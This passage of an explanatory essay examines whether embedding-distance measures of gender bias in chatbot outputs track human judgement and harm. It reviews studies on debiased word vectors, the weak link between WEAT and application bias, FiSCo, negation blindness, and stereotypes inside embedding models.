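A researcher who tried every combination of embedding model and formula could therefore report either that a medical role changes the answers or that it doesn't. A researcher studying gender has the same freedom, and choosing the model and formula before looking at the results would remove it. Embedding the same feedback with a second model also costs very little, since most of the expense is in generating the comments. OpenAI charged 13 cents per million tokens for text-embedding-3-large in January 2025, so embedding 24,000 comments of 500 tokens each, enough for 20 repeats of both versions of 600 essays, would have cost under two dollars.

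## Does a larger distance mean harm? Checks against human judgement and outcomes

Suppose the teacher has repeated every prompt, masked the gendered words and tried two embedding models, and swapping the gender still shifts the feedback's embedding more than chance would. Further calculations on the vectors can't show whether the girl's feedback is worse. That requires evidence from outside the embedding, such as people's judgements of the text or records of what happened to the people it was about.

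Most research comparing embedding measures with human judgement or outcomes is several years old, and it tested the word vectors inside a system rather than distances between a chatbot's outputs. It still matters because later papers cite it in arguments about all kinds of embedding measures.

### Gender after the gender direction is gone

Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, examined word vectors from which Bolukbasi and colleagues had removed the gender direction. They ranked about 26,000 supposedly neutral words by how far each had leaned towards "he" or "she" before the removal, and took the 500 most male and the 500 most female. A clustering program then split these words into two groups using only the altered vectors. The groups matched the original leanings for 92.5% of the words, compared with 99.9% for the unaltered vectors.

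Gonen and Goldberg repeated the test on vectors from a method that collects gender in one entry during training, so that the user can delete that entry. The match fell from 100% to 85.6%. They also trained a classifier on 1,000 strongly gendered words and tested it on 4,000 others. The classifier recovered the original leaning of the test words from the treated vectors alone, with an accuracy of 88.9% for the 2016 method and 96.5% for the deleted-entry method.

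Removing one direction hardly changes how close most words are to one another. "Nurse" is no longer nearer to "she" than to "he", but it is still near "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". Gonen and Goldberg therefore counted the male-leaning words among each word's nearest neighbours. For professions, this count correlated with the original leaning at 0.75 before the removal and 0.61 after it. They conclude that the gender direction is a way to measure a word's gender association but does not determine it.

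The words in the clustering test were extreme cases. The female list included "petite", "mums" and "bra", and the male list included "rookie", "burly" and "training camp", so the program may have separated words about clothing and family from words about sport. That doesn't weaken the argument much, since software that sorts job applications could use topics in the same way. But this example is hypothetical, as Gonen and Goldberg didn't build an application or measure harm.

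### Embedding scores and biased applications

Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) built applications for their paper *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*. They counted 34 recent conference papers that used the association test WEAT or its sentence version, and knew of no research showing that a lower score on either test makes an application fairer.

They trained word embeddings, calculated their WEAT scores, and used the same embeddings in programs for coreference resolution and hate speech detection. Coreference resolution means working out whom a pronoun refers to. In "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients", "he" refers to the physician, and a biased program will make more mistakes when the pronoun is "she". For hate speech detection, in English and Spanish, they measured gender bias as the gap in performance between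 tweets targeting men and tweets targeting women. They then made the embeddings more or less biased, either by removing selected sentences from the training text or by adjusting the vectors directly, and repeated the measurements. If WEAT predicts application bias, the two should rise and fall together.

WEAT scores correlated positively with bias in downstream tasks in only a few conditions. In coreference, the correlation was moderate with word2vec but absent with fastText, which builds its word vectors partly from fragments of words. In hate speech detection, there was no overall correlation in English, and a few of the Spanish correlations were negative. Even before any adjustment, the choice of embedding could reverse the bias. Precision, the share of flagged tweets that really were hateful, was 10 points higher for tweets targeting men than for those targeting women with fastText, but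 4 points lower with word2vec.

Katô and Miyao (2024) argued in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* that the two tests in this comparison measured different biases. The WEAT lists covered subjects such as maths and the arts, while the coreference test covered occupations such as doctor and secretary. Katô and Miyao instead took WEAT's words from the application's test data and used 45 embeddings with different amounts of bias. The rank correlation between WEAT scores and gender bias in coreference was then 0.83 to 0.91, compared with −0.22 to 0.11 for the standard lists. For hate speech, the gender correlations were much weaker even with matched words, ranging from −0.14 to 0.33.

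The high figures come from favourable conditions, because Katô and Miyao varied the bias using much the same words that both tests used. They also warn against replacing the application test with WEAT. An embedding with a WEAT score of zero still had a coreference gap of about 0.1 on a performance scale from 0 to 1.

*Choose Your Lenses* (2022) describes a similar result for language models. An internal measure of gender bias had correlated strongly with several measures of bias in applications when both used the same dataset. The paper repeated the analysis with the internal measure computed on a different dataset, and the measure then explained only 2.5% of the variation.

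An embedding score therefore seems to predict behaviour best when it covers the same words and task as the behaviour, though even then it sometimes fails. A distance between two whole pieces of feedback doesn't isolate particular words or harms, so there is little reason to expect it to predict a specific harm.

### Newer models and their decisions

The evidence on newer language models is mixed. *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (2025) reports that some studies found hardly any link between a model's internal bias and its behaviour after further training for a task, while others found stronger links when the model was only prompted to do the task. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) gives mismatched measures as one possible reason for such disagreements. Using the same measure for the pre-trained model and the prompted tasks, it reports that biases can carry over from one to the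 other.

*Evaluate Bias without Manual Test Sets* (2025) reports the most favourable results for internal measures. Its score, computed from a model's internal representations, correlated positively with every behavioural measure in two of Google's Gemma 2 models, with some correlations close to 1. The score also correlated with the sentence association test SEAT, at 0.79 and 0.73, but this shows only that two measures of association agree.

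Abdullah X (2026), in *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*, tested whether associations carry over into decisions in eight recent models, although for social class, not gender. The models divided 100 points among levels of social status for each of a set of Chilean surnames. Seven of the eight gave significantly more high-status points to surnames typical of the elite than to common ones. Gemini 3.6 Flash gave the elite surnames 62 more.

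The same models then scored invented applicants for university places, jobs, research fellowships and legal aid, with only the name changed. In five models, including Gemini 3.6 Flash, the effect of an elite surname was reliably smaller than a tenth of a standard deviation. Across the eight models, the correlation between association and effect on decisions was 0.20. With so few models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.6 to 0.8, which rules out very little. Decisions also varied so little with surname that a low correlation was likely. There is firmer evidence that a model can make a strong association when asked for it and hardly use it in a decision.

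Qwen 3.7 Max scored applicants lower whenever the profile included a name, by 2.7 points for elite surnames and 3.3 for common ones. Comparing only the elite and common versions would have shown a gap of about half a point and missed the larger effect. A gender swap can likewise miss an effect that both gendered versions share, unless the test includes a version with no gender.

### Does measuring the output solve the problem?

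Bouchard argues that measures computed from a language model's output "better reflect downstream risk" than embedding-based ones, and cites Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues as evidence.

This argument is partly persuasive, because people read a model's output, while an association inside the model may never affect anyone. For the same reason, WEAT's failures with vectors inside an application aren't direct evidence against the gender-swap method.

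However, Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues did not test any measure of generated text. Their reason to distrust one kind of score doesn't make another kind trustworthy. Bouchard's counterfactual cosine similarity compares the text that people read, but it embeds that text first, so anything the embedding model misses or exaggerates affects the score. Bouchard warns that biases in the classifiers for toxicity, stereotypes and sentiment can carry over into the results. The same warning should apply to the embedding model, which is not on that list.

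### What human readers have checked

Very few studies have compared embedding distances between chatbot outputs with human judgements, and none seem to have compared them with grades, hiring decisions or people's ratings of gender bias. Du and colleagues read samples of the feedback but did not test whether a larger distance went with worse treatment.

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Fairness in LLMs Beyond Tokens*, come closest to testing whether a larger distance means harm. Annotators at Amazon read three long responses to the same question and decided which of two was closer in meaning to the third, or whether they were equally close. On 383 cases, similarity based on Sentence-BERT embeddings agreed with the annotators 69% of the time. Two other embedding methods agreed 75% and 77% of the time, and a method that only compared which words appeared agreed 61% of the time.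 Embeddings therefore reflect human judgements of meaning fairly well in long texts, but they disagreed with the annotators in roughly a quarter to a third of cases.

Xu and colleagues' own method, FiSCo, agreed 80% of the time. It splits each response into separate claims and has a language model check each claim against the other response. The similarity is

(αE + βN + γC) / (E + N + C)

where E is the number of claims that the other response supports, C the number it contradicts, and N the number it does neither to. In the basic version α is 1 and the other two weights are 0, so the score is just the share of supported claims.

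The annotators judged similarity, not fairness, so their answers can't show that a distant pair is an unfair one. A second experiment, which seems more relevant, tested whether each method could identify which sets of responses came from different people. For each of 82 questions, GPT-4o wrote two sets of ten responses for one invented person and a third set for another. Counterfactual cosine similarity was right 65% of the time and FiSCo 70%. Guessing would probably be right about 50% of the time, because a toxicity score that was nearly always zero got 51%.

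But the invented people could differ in much more than gender. In the published example about career planning, the woman is a recent graduate with excellent results, and the man is middle-aged with over ten years of relevant experience. A good adviser would give them different advice. The experiment shows which methods detect a difference, and a method earned credit for reporting bias even when the difference was sensible.

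A direct test would not be hard to run. Teachers could rate the comments for usefulness and respect without knowing which version of an essay each comment came from, and researchers could check whether larger distances go with larger gaps in the ratings. Comparing the students' grades after they revise their essays would come closer to measuring harm.

### False alarms and misses

Even without such a study, single sentences show that a larger distance does not always mean more harm. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives an example using SONAR, a sentence-embedding model. A long sentence states that more funding "may be available" for a grant programme. Changing this to "may very well be available" gave a cosine similarity of 0.96, while negating one of the sentences gave 0.98. The cosine distance was twice as large for the nearly harmless change (0.04) as for the one that reversed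 the meaning (0.02), so any cut-off that flagged the negation would also flag the nearly harmless change.

This is one hand-picked example, but embedding models are well known to handle negation poorly. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) calls this "negation blindness" and reports that most of the general-purpose embedding models tested failed a simple negation test. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) notes that "I go to school" and "I do not go to school" have a high cosine similarity, and describes an attempt to fix the problem by training an embedding model further on examples of negation and hedging.

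A chatbot might write references for two equally good candidates that share the same 300 words, except that one ends "I recommend her for the post" and the other "I do not recommend her for the post". If the embedding is an average of word vectors, the distance between the letters would be tiny because they differ by only two words. The distance would be much larger if the chatbot recommended both candidates but phrased every sentence differently. Sentence-embedding models don't simply average word vectors, but the SONAR example suggests that they can have the same problem.

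Checking individual claims helps, but the basic version of FiSCo can still give harmful and harmless differences the same score. Suppose two letters contain ten claims each, agree on nine, and contradict each other on whether to hire the candidate. Their score is 18/20, or 0.9. The score would also be 0.9 if the tenth claims were harmless remarks on unrelated subjects, because contradictory and unrelated claims both count as zero. Setting β, the weight for unrelated claims, to 0.5 would raise the harmless pair's score to 0.95 and leave the contradictory pair's at 0.9.

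For tasks that end in a verdict, comparing the verdicts is simpler. When Parziale and colleagues tested GPT-4o mini on detecting toxicity, 98.7% of answer pairs fell below their similarity threshold and so counted as unfair. The similarity score compares the whole wording of the answers, so a pair can fail even if both answers reach the same verdict.

### When the answer should depend on gender

For clinical chatbots, which may need to recommend different screening tests to women and men, Bouchard's framework omits the counterfactual measures and keeps only those for toxicity and stereotyping.

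Dropping the comparison between women and men avoids false alarms, but it also misses real harm. A clinical chatbot could be right to mention cervical screening only to women and still be wrong to take their chest pain less seriously than men's. It would be better to limit the comparison to cases where sex should make no difference, as the emergency-triage audit did by leaving out pregnancies and prostate complaints.

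Treating everyone alike can do harm. Suppose a disease affects 10 in 100 men and 2 in 100 women. A perfect test would flag 10 men and 2 women, a gap of 8, and miss nobody. A bad test might flag 5 of each, which looks equal, but miss half of the sick men. Bouchard therefore recommends comparing error rates for disease prediction, especially how often the system misses people who need treatment. Similarly, if two patients get identical medical advice, the embedding distance is zero even if the advice is wrong for one of them.

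### The embedding model has associations of its own

The embedding model used to measure bias can also contain stereotypes. *Bias in Text Embedding Models* (Rakivnenko, Maslej and colleagues, 2024) measured how strongly nine models associated occupations with "woman" or "man", and with "girl" or "boy". Nurse and homemaker often leaned female, and manager and captain often leaned male, but the results varied considerably between models. The strongest female lean was about 0.15 in Amazon's model, for secretary, and about 0.035 in AI21's, for nurse. BERT leaned male for most occupations, while Llama 2 leaned female for all of them, including construction worker.

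A lean that applies to every occupation probably has more to do with the vectors for "woman" and "man" than with stereotypes about particular occupations. The sizes of the leans are also hard to compare across models, because some models place all their vectors closer together than others do. Disagreements within a single model are more informative. For example, Cohere's model placed accountant and lawyer closer to "girl" than to "boy", but closer to "man" than to "woman". A female lean for sheriff, one of the odder results, came from a model whose name marks it as a Chinese-language version.

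These results are for single words in models that are now old. The OpenAI model was text-embedding-ada-002, a predecessor of the one Du and colleagues used. But if newer models have similar associations, those associations could distort the distance between two pieces of feedback.

Suppose that changing "he" to "she" alone moves the feedback by 0.1 along the gender direction. The chatbot also praises the girl for being caring and the boy for leadership. An embedding model that associates caring with women might add another 0.05, for a total of 0.15. If the praise were swapped, the association would subtract 0.05, leaving 0.05. The contributions to the squared distance are 0.15² = 0.0225 and 0.05² = 0.0025, respectively. In an embedding model without the association, both would be 0.01.

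The chatbot gave the same two kinds of praise in both cases, but the gender direction contributes nine times as much for the stereotyped pair. That might suit someone looking for stereotypes, but the size of the effect depends on the embedding model, and a difference that runs against the stereotype could nearly disappear. Removing the gender direction from the embedding model may not help much, since Gonen and Goldberg found that gendered words stayed close together afterwards.

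### What a count can show

In *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025) asked ten language models to write the opening of a story about someone in each of 106 occupations, 75 times per occupation. The prompts didn't mention gender. A program then inferred each main character's gender from the name, and its results matched the researchers' hand labels for 98.8% of a sample.

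Women made up at least 80% of the characters in 35 occupations, and men in only 5. In the median occupation, every model made fewer than 20% of the characters men, whereas the median share of men in the American workforce data was 47%. Chen and colleagues suspect that training on human preferences and example answers caused the skew towards women. They point to GPT-2 XL, an older model without such training, which made 82% of its main characters men. But that model also differs from the newer ones in size and training text, so the comparison can't isolate the cause.

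The order of the occupations remained stereotyped. When pairs of occupations were compared by which was more male, GPT-4o mini's output matched a survey of people's stereotypes for about 84% of pairs and the workforce figures for about 80%. All ten models were closer to the survey than to the workforce figures, though for some the gap was small. A model can therefore write about far more women than men and still order jobs by gender in a way that is close to people's stereotypes.

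The gender-swap method could not have found any of this, because the prompts contained no gender to swap. Comparing each model's stories with a balanced collection would not have shown the direction either. Let F and M be the centroids of stories about women and about men. A collection in which a share p of the characters are women has its centroid at pF + (1 − p)M, so its Euclidean distance from an evenly balanced collection is

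|p − 0.5| × |F − M|

The distance is the same for 82% women as for 82% men, so GPT-2 XL would get the same score as a newer model with the opposite imbalance. Counting the names would distinguish them.
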